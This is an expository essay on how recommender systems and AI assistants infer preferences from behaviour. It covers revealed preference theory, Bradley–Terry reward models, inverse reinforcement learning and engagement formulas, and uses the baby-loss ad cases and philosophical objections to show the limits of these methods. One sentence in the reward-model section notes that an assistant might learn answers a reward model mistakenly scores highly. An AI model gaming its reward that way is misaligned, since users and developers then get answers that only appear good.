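# Human Self-Determination, Changing Identity and Revealed Preference in AI Design

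## The concepts and the systems that need them

Recommender systems, advertising systems and AI assistants choose things for people, such as the next video, the advert beside a message, or the content and tone of an answer. They base these choices on a model of what each person wants, which software builds mostly from that person's past behaviour. People change, but a model built from their past can keep shaping what they see. This matters for human self-determination, the capacity of people to form, revise and act on their own values and aims. Computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have all worked on the problem, but they use the same few words to mean different things.

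Hayley Dawe was expecting twins after three failed rounds of IVF. She joined online groups for parents of twins and searched the web for advice. Then scans showed that first one twin and then the other had died. She found other women on Facebook who were going through the same thing, but the BBC's *The women taking Meta to task after their baby loss* reports that the site also showed her adverts for maternity wear, pregnancy pillows and pregnancy tracker apps. Facebook let users hide adverts on certain topics, including wrestling, chocolate and board games, but she found that pregnancy was not one of them. She marked some of the adverts as spam, but they were still appearing three weeks later.

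There is some evidence that the spam button was broken. Arturo Bejar, a former senior manager at Facebook's owner, Meta, told the BBC that it "was not connected to anything". He left in 2021, so his account may not fit the system Dawe used, and Meta replied that its systems "aren't perfect" and that it keeps refining them. An earlier case suggests that a working button would not have been enough. Gillian Brockell, who had a stillbirth in 2018, had left plenty of evidence that something was wrong. Euronews (2018) recounts how her searches went from maternity dresses to "baby not moving". According to Fox News, when she marked baby adverts as not relevant to her, adverts for strollers and nursing bras followed, and she concluded that the software now classed her as having given birth. The software had apparently treated her correction as more behaviour from which to infer her situation.

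### The problem as posed in 2019

An attempt to state the general problem came from two researchers at the consulting firm Accenture. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, wanted to define self-determination, identity and mutability (the capacity to change) "in the language of AI Systems". Their examples are identity transitions such as a gender transition, a divorce or a change of career. Their fear is what they call algorithmic determinism: a machine-learning system sorts a person into a category, selects things to suit the category, and takes the person's response as confirmation, until the category is permanent in practice. They make three assumptions:

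1. Users' preferences are mutable, that is, not constant.
2. What users click, rate and otherwise do is an imperfect measure of their actual preferences.
3. Bias that accumulates in the data, from selection, measurement and other causes, will inevitably affect how users interact with the system.

Few people would dispute the assumption that preferences change, but it provides no way to tell a change from noise. Rakova and Chowdhury themselves cite studies in which people gave the same item different ratings on different occasions.

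The claim about imperfect measurement holds only if an actual preference exists behind the clicks. Yet Rakova and Chowdhury also write that identity and preferences are "ultimately impossible to quantify". In *Recommended Selves* (2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown draws on psychological work suggesting that people construct some preferences only when someone asks for them. In those cases, no preference existed beforehand for the clicks to measure, even imperfectly.

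The assumption about bias concerns the data more than the user. It turns a single error into a feedback loop, because a skewed record changes what the system offers and therefore what the user does next. Rakova and Chowdhury's proposed remedy includes barrier-to-exit, a metric for the effort a user must make before a system recognises a changed preference.

### How the systems learn

Brown describes how a social media recommender builds a feed in stages. It first removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules, then cuts what is left, potentially millions of items, to around 500 plausible candidates. It scores each candidate by how engaging the user will probably find it, then adjusts the order so that, for instance, one creator does not fill the page. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula in which a predicted comment counts three times as much as a predicted like and a predicted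 share ten times as much, with deductions for probable clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news.

The system bases its predictions mainly on the past behaviour of users it classes as similar. If Facebook's advertising works the same way, its model of Dawe was largely a model of people who had behaved like Dawe. Most people who join groups for parents of twins and look up pregnancy advice do go on to need a pram.

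Rakova and Chowdhury borrow a description of the cycle from Jiang and colleagues. At step $t$, the model $\Theta_t$ offers a list of items $a_t$. The user, whose current interests are $\mu_t$, responds with clicks $c_t$. The next model, $\Theta_{t+1}$, takes both $a_t$ and $c_t$ into account. The user's next interests, $\mu_{t+1}$, may also depend on $\mu_t$, $a_t$ and $c_t$.

To find out whether the user or the model is in charge, Rakova and Chowdhury borrow from engineering the idea of supervisory control, in which a human operator plans, programs, monitors and sometimes overrides an automatic process such as the flight of an aircraft. They redraw the cycle with the user supervising the model, then with the model supervising the user, and find that both drawings represent the cycle adequately. The formal description doesn't identify the user as the one who decides, so if self-determination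 matters here, its definition has to come from outside that description.

A chat assistant learns from people in two ways. During training, developers collect human judgements of its answers and use them to fit a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. The reward function then pushes the model towards answers that people in general tend to rate well. What the assistant learns about a particular user goes into its memory, a store of notes from earlier chats that the software feeds into later ones. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, values memory for tailoring conversations to the user but warns of a downside as it accumulates.

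An AI assistant's memory of a user can consist largely of inference. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) discusses Google's demonstration of a tool that moves memories from other assistants into Gemini. The memories arrive as a log that software has assembled from passing remarks over months of chats. Gaertner writes that the log contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant".

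An AI's memory can become outdated even when the user wrote it. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling his research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. His field then moved towards preprints and papers from AI laboratories, and for months the tool filtered out much of the best material without showing an error. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports a test in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

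### Self-determination in philosophy, psychology and law

Philosophers use "self-determination" more or less as a synonym for personal autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, explain it as self-rule, which means developing one's own sense of what matters and making the important decisions of one's life by it. They distinguish this from the engineer's "functional autonomy", which a robot vacuum cleaner has because it runs without anyone steering it, even though it cannot weigh up a new goal. On their account, even an undeveloped capacity for self-rule gives other people duties, since otherwise people whose upbringing kept them from becoming autonomous would have no grounds for complaint. Full autonomy requires not only the capacity but also its use, self-respect, and respect from others.

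In psychology, "self-determination" belongs to a theory of motivation. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, posit innate needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (connection with other people). They hold that neglecting any of these needs harms people, whether or not they consciously value it. Ryan and Deci (2022), in *Self-Determination Theory*, define autonomy as acting with "a full sense of volition, endorsement, and choice", as opposed to acting under pressure from rewards, threats or guilt. They distinguish autonomy from independence, so a person can depend on a partner autonomously. By the same reasoning, someone could rely on an AI assistant all day without losing autonomy, provided they did so willingly.

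A sense of volition can mislead. Laitinen and Sahlgren distinguish the *sense* of autonomy, which is fallible, from autonomy itself. For example, a recommender might change someone's tastes over several years until they watch what it suggests with complete willingness. They would say they feel very free, but a philosopher would still ask where that willingness came from.

Lawyers use "self-determination" in a narrower sense. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, on a national census, set out a right to "informational self-determination": individuals' authority, in principle, to decide on the disclosure and use of their personal data. The judges reasoned that computers could store data indefinitely and combine them into nearly complete personality profiles, whose accuracy and use the person could not control. People unsure of what others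 know about them may avoid unusual behaviour or stay away from a political meeting, and so lose some of their freedom to plan and decide. The judges also refused to treat any item of data as insignificant in itself, because linking it with other data can give it a new meaning.

The court held that personal data also reflect social reality and that overriding public interests can justify restrictions on the right. A later order, summarised in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Domestic fundamental rights remain the primary standard of review* (2019), extends some protection to dealings between private parties, without giving anyone unconditional control over their data. The order also links freedom to personal change, since people's beliefs and behaviour develop and the law must give them a chance to move on. It bases this point on the broader right of personality, not on informational self-determination,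 which it treats separately.

Dawe's case shows how much these meanings can differ. She knew what she wanted and acted on it, so her capacity for self-rule looks intact. But she lacked influence over the profile, which is the lawyers' concern.

### Identity, and desires about desires

"Identity" is similarly ambiguous. Numerical identity is being the same person at two times. Narrative identity is who a person takes themselves to be, as expressed in the story they tell of their life. Philosophers disagree about what numerical identity consists in, but on any ordinary view the Dawe who joined the twin groups and the Dawe who marked the adverts as spam are one person. When someone says they are a different person after a bereavement or a conversion, they normally mean that their narrative identity has changed.

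Online services handle numerical identity fairly well. Accounts and passwords exist to establish that today's user is the same person as yesterday's. Narrative identity is much harder to store, and deleting the past does not capture it either. In the BBC report, Hayley Compton describes losing a daughter at 40 weeks and since then having two children and two miscarriages. She says she is a mother to two babies she can hold in her arms and three she holds in her heart. A profile that recorded only the two would misrepresent her, and so would one that led a service to keep showing her pram advertisements for the other three.

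People can also have conflicting desires. A first-order desire is a desire for something, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about desires, such as wanting not to want the cigarette. The standard example is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who has a first-order desire to take the drug and another to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. The desire to take the drug moves him instead, and Frankfurt calls him a "passive bystander" to the forces that do so. Frankfurt contrasts him with an addict who has no view about which desire should move him. Counting doses alone would not distinguish the two men.

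Brown describes second-order desires as those people reflectively endorse, but a person can have a second-order desire without endorsing it. For example, a man might have a second-order desire to enjoy opera because his parents thought he should, but on reflection reject that ambition as theirs.

English courts have had to decide whether this kind of inner conflict affects consent. A gambler known as RTM sued the operator of Sky Betting and Gaming. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, he called his own gambling "compulsive, out of control and destructive" and said the company had used his data to target him with marketing that fed it. In January 2025 the High Court found that he had not given legally operative consent, but the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in 2026. SCL's *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising case* (2026) explains that consent depends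 on what the person did or communicated, viewed objectively, and not on their state of mind or vulnerability. The case now returns to the High Court, as SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026) reports. One practical argument for the objective test is that a company cannot observe its customers' states of mind. But the test judges the unwilling gambler's consent by the same sort of evidence that a recommender uses.

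### Mutable objects and changing people

Rakova and Chowdhury took the word "mutability" from programming. In object-oriented programming, an object bundles data with the operations on that data. A program can modify an object after creating it only if the object is mutable. In Python, for example, a list is mutable, so a program can add an item to an existing list. A piece of text is immutable, so code that appears to change a letter creates a second piece of text and leaves the original unchanged. Programmers often choose immutability so that the rest of the program can rely on the value not changing.

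The comparison works well for profiles. A profile's designer decides which parts later evidence may overwrite, so a date of birth almost never changes while a favourite kind of film often does. A designer who treats gender or religion like date of birth assumes, perhaps without noticing, that people almost never change in these respects. The comparison also captures numerical identity fairly well, since a list that grows longer is still the same list.

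Mutability works less well as a description of the people themselves. An object is mutable no matter which code changes it, but self-determination depends centrally on who makes the change. A user whose preferences a feed could rewrite freely would be mutable but hardly self-determined, so mutability may be necessary for self-determination but cannot be sufficient. Overwriting a value also discards the old one, whereas Compton's account of herself includes her past. And a programmer can inspect an object's state exactly, while Rakova and Chowdhury treat a person's preferences as unobservable variables that the data only sample.

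The word "immutable" also fits the machine poorly, since very little in a working recommender is immutable in the programmer's sense. Rakova and Chowdhury themselves describe the model $\Theta$ as updating at every step. The record of past events does stay fixed, because a user cannot undo a past click, but that record may be accurate, as Dawe did join those groups. The more likely fault is that the system kept giving too much weight to that evidence after it had stopped describing her. An "immutable classification" of a person must then mean one that changes too slowly, or only after too much work by the user. That is a matter of degree, which the programmer's yes-or-no distinction cannot express.

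## How systems infer preferences from behaviour

Every profile starts with an inference from what a person did to what they want. Economists worked out the standard form of that inference long before recommender systems existed. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their purchases. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first.

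### The weak axiom

An observer can build a ranking out of such choices only if they are consistent. Samuelson's test for consistency is the weak axiom of revealed preference. For people who pick exactly one option each time, the axiom roughly requires that someone who chooses $x$ from a set containing $y$ never chooses $y$ from any set containing $x$ (Kops and Tsakas, 2026, *Choice via AI*).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that violates the axiom. A visitor at a friend's house can stay for tea or go home, and stays. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home. The first choice ranks tea above home and the second ranks home above tea, although both were available each time. Few people would call the visitor confused, because the visitor learned something from the offer of cocaine about what staying would involve.

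An economist could keep the axiom by treating "tea" and "tea with someone who is offering cocaine" as different options. But Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, describes the worry that if options can always be redescribed in this way, any inconsistency can be explained away and the axioms no longer rule anything out. Redescribing the options also requires the observer to know which differences mattered. A recommender that logs only which video someone watched, and not what else was on the screen, would lack the information to do this.

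The weak axiom also compares choices made at different times, so it assumes the person's ranking stays fixed between them. Suppose a shopper buys four apples and three oranges when apples cost £1 and oranges £2. She spends £10, which would also have bought six apples and two oranges. A month later the prices have swapped, and she buys six apples and two oranges for £14, although her earlier basket would have cost £11. She has violated the axiom. She may have been careless or may now like oranges less, but the test gives the same result in both cases.

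If an observer sees a person's choices from every possible set of two or three options, the weak axiom guarantees a ranking without loops. Nobody has that much data about real shoppers. According to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Preferences*, social scientists therefore need the strong axiom, which also excludes longer loops, such as choosing A over B, B over C and then C over A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that some utility function can account for a limited record of purchases exactly when the record satisfies a slightly looser version of the strong axiom.

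### What the representation theorem says about the mind

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the basic representation theorem: for a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the person's ranking is complete (it covers every pair) and transitive (it has no loops).

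These numbers show only the order of a person's preferences. If someone ranks holidays in Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam from best to worst, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking no better than 100, 2 and 1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to measure the distances between options. Suppose the person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Even so, two people can have identical numbers when one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives.

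The theorem doesn't show that anyone has these numbers in their head. It shows that the person chooses *as if* maximising them. Thoma lists three further assumptions that an observer needs in order to read beliefs and desires off choices:

1. The person's choices mostly reflect their preferences.
2. The person mostly obeys the axioms.
3. The numbers correspond to the person's actual beliefs and desires.

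She finds the third assumption problematic even for someone who satisfies the other two, because other representations might fit the same choices. Many decision theorists avoid the difficulty by treating utility only as a convenient summary of preferences. Philosophers have also objected to the first assumption, often with people like Frankfurt's unwilling addict in mind.

Samuelson's evidence is a choice and the set of options available. His method leaves out the chooser's reasons and any hesitation, and it provides no evidence about options that nobody offered.

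### Choices with noise: the Bradley–Terry model

People often choose differently from the same two options on different days. The weak axiom counts this as a failure, but a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 makes use of it. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the utilities of A and B, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

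When the utilities are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. When A's utility is higher by 1, the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 1/1.37$, or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. An observer can also work backwards from choices to utilities. If someone picks tea over coffee 73 times in 100, the estimated difference is about 1 in favour of tea. If the same person picks coffee over cocoa 73% of the time, the differences add up to about 2, and the model predicts, perhaps wrongly, that they will pick tea over cocoa 88% of the time.

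Differences in utility now have a size, without the need for lotteries, but that size is measured relative to how inconsistent the person's choices are. Someone who mildly prefers tea but orders it every day will get a larger utility difference than someone who loves tea but has coffee one day in four.

The model also ignores the order of the choices, because it holds the utilities fixed. If a woman orders tea 73 times in a row, then gives it up and orders coffee 27 times, she gets the same score as someone who placed the same 100 orders in random sequence. The model gives her a 73% chance of ordering tea next.

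### Reward models

The reward function used to train a chat assistant commonly comes from this same formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates the process with a question about who the South African president is. One AI model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check recent sources. The human rater preferred the second answer.

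Developers collect many such comparisons and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number. Suppose it initially scores the Zuma answer at 1.5 and the Ramaphosa answer, which the rater preferred, at 0.5. The preferred answer scores one point lower, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the rater's choice a probability of only 27%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.31. If training swaps the two scores, the probability rises to 73% and the penalty falls to 0.31. When developers then train the assistant on these scores, they usually add a second penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, since it might otherwise learn to give answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

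Only differences between scores matter here, so adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by measures such as how well it predicts comparisons outside its training data, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

Each case records which of two answers one person preferred, but not why. The rater may have preferred the Ramaphosa answer because it was more up to date, because it was longer, or because it included the advice to check. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a model trained on verdicts without reasons has to infer which qualities mattered from patterns across similar examples, and tends to rely on superficial ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is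 wrong.

Fitting one model to all raters' comparisons hides the differences between raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the model assumes no rater effects, transitive preferences and a single scale of reward, and notes that real data often violate these assumptions. If 73% of raters always prefer short answers and 27% always prefer long ones, the fitted difference in reward between short and long answers is about 1, the same as if every rater moderately preferred short answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling raters doesn't recover a neutral "human preference". The score depends partly on how the developers sampled the comparisons, and the person who uses the assistant may never have rated anything.

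### Inverse reinforcement learning

A reward model learns from answers to a question that someone asked, while inverse reinforcement learning works from ordinary behaviour. The inverse method searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour, reversing the usual reinforcement learning problem of finding behaviour that earns as much reward as possible under a given reward function.

Suppose a driver can go to work by the motorway or by a slower coast road. An engineer records the driver's trips and decides which features of a trip the driver's reward might depend on, such as minutes and scenery. The software tries a weight for each feature, calculates how a driver with those weights would probably behave, and adjusts the weights until the recorded trips are as likely as possible.

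The calculation needs an assumption about how reliably she does what is best by her own lights. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, identify the most common one as Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a choice $c$ is

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the utility the person expects from choice $c$, and $\beta$ measures how rational they are. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. As $\beta$ grows, they come closer to always picking the best option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

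If the driver takes the coast road on 73% of mornings, a $\beta$ of 1 implies that the coast road is better for her by 1, while a $\beta$ of 2 implies a difference of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.5 a difference of 2. The data determine only the product of $\beta$ and the difference, so a careful driver (high $\beta$) who slightly prefers the coast road looks the same as a careless one (low $\beta$) who loves it. The driver could even hate the coast road and keep choosing it against her own wishes, which would correspond to a negative $\beta$, and critics of the method have taken this possibility seriously.

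The word "expects" in the definition also matters, because expectations can be wrong. If the driver takes the coast road because she wrongly believes that the motorway is closed, software that assumes her beliefs are accurate will conclude that she likes the coast. It will make a similar mistake if she takes that road to reach her daughter's school and the engineer did not include schools among the features. The method ignores anything missing from the list of features, and it assumes that the reward function stays the same over the recorded period.

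Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, but only random ones, which become rarer the worse they are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people also make systematic mistakes, such as misjudging very high and very low probabilities. If a gambler consistently overrates his chances, software with a high $\beta$ would treat his bets as evidence that he values betting highly. It would infer the same about RTM, who called his own gambling compulsive.

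### A recommender's value formula

Social media feeds mostly rely on a simpler calculation. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work*, by Luke Thorburn, Priyanjana Bengani and Jonathan Stray, calls it the value model. It is mainly a weighted sum of the probabilities that the user will interact with an item in various ways. Brown reproduces their simplified formula, which includes likes, comments, shares and expected dwell time, or how long the user is expected to look at the item.

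Suppose the system is choosing between a bicycle repair tutorial and a video about a celebrity feud. The table applies the formula's weights to invented predictions, with dwell time in minutes.

| Prediction | Weight | Tutorial | Contribution | Feud | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
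| Dwell time | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| **Total** | | | **2.10** | | **2.23** |

The feud wins narrowly, although the user is four times as likely to like the tutorial. If the designers halved the weight on shares, the tutorial would win by 2.05 to 1.83, with no change in the user's behaviour. Units matter too, because if dwell time were measured in seconds and its weight stayed at 4, the other terms would hardly affect the result.

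The Bradley–Terry model infers utilities from the person's choices. Here, only the predictions come from behaviour, and people at the company typically set the weights. The weights reflect more than how much users are supposed to care about each action. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on X's published ranking code, notes that the code gives rarer actions larger weights partly because their small probabilities would otherwise barely affect the total. KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), from an expert group on recommender systems, asks platforms to publish their weights and the sources of their input data.

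The system's evidence is the past interactions of the user and of similar users, and the weights in its formula stay fixed until someone changes them. The formula doesn't account for why a person stopped at a video, which in one of Brown's examples was that his spouse had started talking to him. It also can't count an item as rejected if the user never saw it. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), some platforms' inputs can also include stated preferences, such as answers to survey questions about whether the user wants more of a certain type of content.

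### What newer systems add

Preference datasets can now include written critiques or a judgement on each of several rules, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes. These preserve some of the reasons for a verdict, which a simple comparison omits. The verdict can also come from another AI model. Developers might write a principle, such as not encouraging people to bet more than they can afford, and have a model judge which of two answers follows it better. Those verdicts can then replace human ones in the same Bradley–Terry formula. An assistant trained this way need not treat a compulsive bet as evidence of what the user wants, but its standard comes from whoever wrote the principle, and the user's own behaviour may play no part in it.

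A summary of a user in ordinary language, like the memory log that Gaertner discussed, can record changes, reasons and wishes that a score cannot. It might say that someone used to cycle to work, stopped after an accident and misses it. However, a score can be tested by checking whether it predicts the user's next choice. There is no equally obvious test for a note such as "prefers short answers", which the system may have based on a single hurried afternoon.

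The assistant also has to interpret the user's words correctly. Kops and Tsakas imagine someone who asks an AI for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and receives one from a political science journal. The AI may rank papers differently from the user, or it may just interpret "economics" more broadly. In their model, an AI picks the best option from its own interpretation of the request, and more than one ranking usually fits its recommendations. In one of their examples, with three options, the recommendations show that the AI ranks the first above the second, but the third could be anywhere in the ranking. Someone who has liked every suggestion so far could therefore still be relying on an AI that ranks options differently from them.

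## Objections to equating choice with true preference

These methods all treat choices as evidence of preferences. Many economists go further and say that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choices. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds that people use the name "revealed preference theory" for three different things:

1. a research programme that builds utility functions from records of choices;
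2. the claim that economists should use no evidence except choices;
3. the claim that "preference", as economists use the word, just describes how someone chooses.

Someone could use the programme's tools every day and reject both claims.

Economists also use inferred preferences to predict choices and to justify policies. To predict, they fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to infer what people would choose from other sets of options, as Bernheim and Rangel explain in a passage that Beck quotes. To justify a policy, they argue that it gives people more of what they prefer. The economist Woodford notes that such arguments take the relevant preferences to be those people express in the marketplace. A social media company can use the same data for both purposes. Its software predicts that a user will watch a video, and the company counts the watching as a sign that it served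 the user well. Some of the objections below weaken only the justification.

### Choices depend on beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable" in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024). His best-known argument against it concerns belief:

1. What people choose depends on what they want and on what they believe about their options.
2. Different wants, combined with different beliefs, can lead to the same choice.
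3. So nobody can infer what a person wants from a choice without knowing what the person believed.

Beck retells a case in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly, and won't benefit Sam by serving it. The case therefore counts against using choice either to predict behaviour or to judge what is good for someone. *Private and Public Preferences* gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. He reveals that he would rather riot than not, which is a truism, but he doesn't reveal that he wants a change of government, since he may only think it dangerous to stay out of the riot.

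In *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), Johanna Thoma accepts a "limited mentalism": economists must take account of beliefs when they describe a person's options, but they can still treat preferences as patterns of choice among those options. According to Beck, Thoma requires the description to be consistent with what the person believes and to include any feature that would change the person's choice if they believed it was present or absent. Under these conditions, Sam chose "a spoonful of avocado cream", so the choice no longer shows a taste for wasabi.

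Beck replies that the second condition relies on the motives Thoma wanted to leave out. In one of her examples, a woman drinks coffee on an ordinary day but tea before an important meeting, because she wants to stay calm. The meeting belongs in the description of her options and the colour of her mug doesn't, which Beck explains by saying that the woman cares only about the meeting. Thoma could answer that an experimenter can vary the meetings and the mugs separately and watch what the woman drinks, without any theory of her motives. That seems right for a laboratory. A recommender's operator can run similar experiments on what appears on the screen, but the user's beliefs about it are much harder to vary or record.

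### Consistency depends on aims

In a 1993 paper, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen describes a visitor who stays for tea but goes home when the friend also offers cocaine. Sen argues that two acts, unlike two statements, conflict only in light of what the person is trying to do. An observer who doesn't know the person's aims therefore can't tell whether a violation of the weak axiom is a mistake.

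In another of Sen's examples, a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. She violates the axiom, because she chooses nothing over the apple in one case and the apple over nothing in the other. She is only being polite, and someone who knew that could predict both choices.

Sen also denied that people always choose what they think is best for themselves. In his 1973 paper on behaviour and preference, he discussed two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. Each would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other did, but both would do better if they both stayed silent than if they both confessed. They might stay silent by acting *as if* each cared about the other. An observer would then infer from their choices a concern that neither has.

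In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen used "commitment" to mean acting on a principle even when doing so leaves one worse off. He illustrated it with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains, but admits that he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since he got that apple. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, his choice would have been poor evidence that he preferred it.

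Sen's remedy was to allow a person several rankings, such as one by self-interest and another by moral principle, together with a ranking of those rankings. For example, three options can be ranked in six ways, leaving out ties. A person might then rank those six on moral grounds, from the best one to act on to the worst. Their choices show at most which ranking they acted on, not which one they think they ought to act on.

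Hausman brings commitment back into preference by defining a preference as a "total" evaluation, a ranking that takes account of everything the person considers relevant, including moral principles. On this view, the polite boy does prefer to take the small apple, all things considered. An observer can then still use preferences to predict choices, provided the observer describes the options well enough. But satisfying the boy's preference no longer means making him better off, so an argument that his choice shows what is good for him needs another premise.

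### People act against their own judgement

Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire. If her choices were her true preferences, she would have nothing to regret. But people do regret what they keep doing, so either their choices can differ from their true preferences or they are mistaken about themselves when they feel that regret.

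A lawyer who wants to leave her job and paint might, after ten years in the office, have provided about two thousand observations of choosing law and perhaps none of choosing painting. These would support a sound prediction that she will go to work tomorrow, so this objection is mainly about whether they justify offering her more legal work. A careers service that sent her only legal vacancies would predict her behaviour accurately while helping to keep her in a life she wants to leave. The prediction could also fail if her circumstances changed, for example if she inherited enough money to stop working.

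Some economists respond to such cases by trying to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* calls this "preference purification" and criticises it for picturing a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. If someone's choice depends on how a question is worded, removing the effect of the wording may not reveal a settled preference, because there may not be one. Similarly, the lawyer's real self is not obviously a painter, since people can be as vain or mistaken when they reflect as when they act.

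This reply works well against anyone who claims to have recovered a person's complete set of true preferences, but less well against the lawyer's complaint. She can sincerely say that she would rather be painting without having an inner rational agent, and anyone who ignored her statement would be leaving out evidence.

### Preferences adapt to deprivation

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences. People who can't have something often stop wanting it, without deciding to and perhaps without noticing. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

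Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the position of women. Nussbaum wrote about Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala, in southern India. Men there earned more and could move up to better jobs, but she had come to accept this as the way things were. The argument from her case is that long deprivation can lower what people want, and that a want lowered in this way is weak evidence of what would be good for them. So an employer could satisfy all the preferences Jayamma showed at work and still be treating her badly.

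Predictions may be very accurate in such cases while the deprivation lasts. If a woman never applied for managerial posts, a job site could predict that she wouldn't apply next week either. The prediction might fail once she met another woman who had got such a job. But even while it held, it wouldn't justify concluding that hiding those posts serves her.

However, adaptation can't always discredit a preference, because everyone's wants develop under some limits. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess has adapted too, but few would say that her love of chess isn't genuine. The critic therefore needs a way to tell good adaptation from bad. It may also be disrespectful to tell poor people that they don't know what they want. Some may want equal pay very much but see no point in asking for it, in which case their behaviour reflects a belief about their chances rather than an adapted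 preference.

Nussbaum's solution was a list of capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, that everyone should have regardless of what they currently want. The list gives her a reason to object to Jayamma's treatment even if Jayamma doesn't, but someone has to decide what goes on it.

### Some options have no ranking

A utility function needs a complete ranking, but people can fail to rank two options without being indifferent between them. Suppose a graduate can become a lawyer, $L$, or a philosopher, $P$, and ranks neither career above the other. She prefers $L^+$, the same legal career with £500 more in salary, to $L$. If she were indifferent between $L$ and $P$, she would also have to prefer $L^+$ to $P$. But the extra £500 doesn't make her prefer the legal career to philosophy, so she wasn't indifferent.

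Some philosophers conclude that the careers can't be compared at all. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that they are "on a par", a fourth possibility alongside better, worse and equal. On either view, no single set of utilities can represent the graduate's attitudes, because $P$ would need the same utility as both $L$ and $L^+$. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the same problem for AI systems that represent someone's values with a single reward function, since a person may have no fixed rate of exchange between, say, income and intellectual freedom.

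This can make the Bradley–Terry model predict choices wrongly. Suppose in repeated trials the graduate picks $L$ over $P$ half the time, and $L^+$ over $L$ 73% of the time. The model then gives $L$ and $P$ equal utilities, so it predicts she will also pick $L^+$ over $P$ 73% of the time. But if the careers are on a par, she might pick $L^+$ over $P$ only about half the time.

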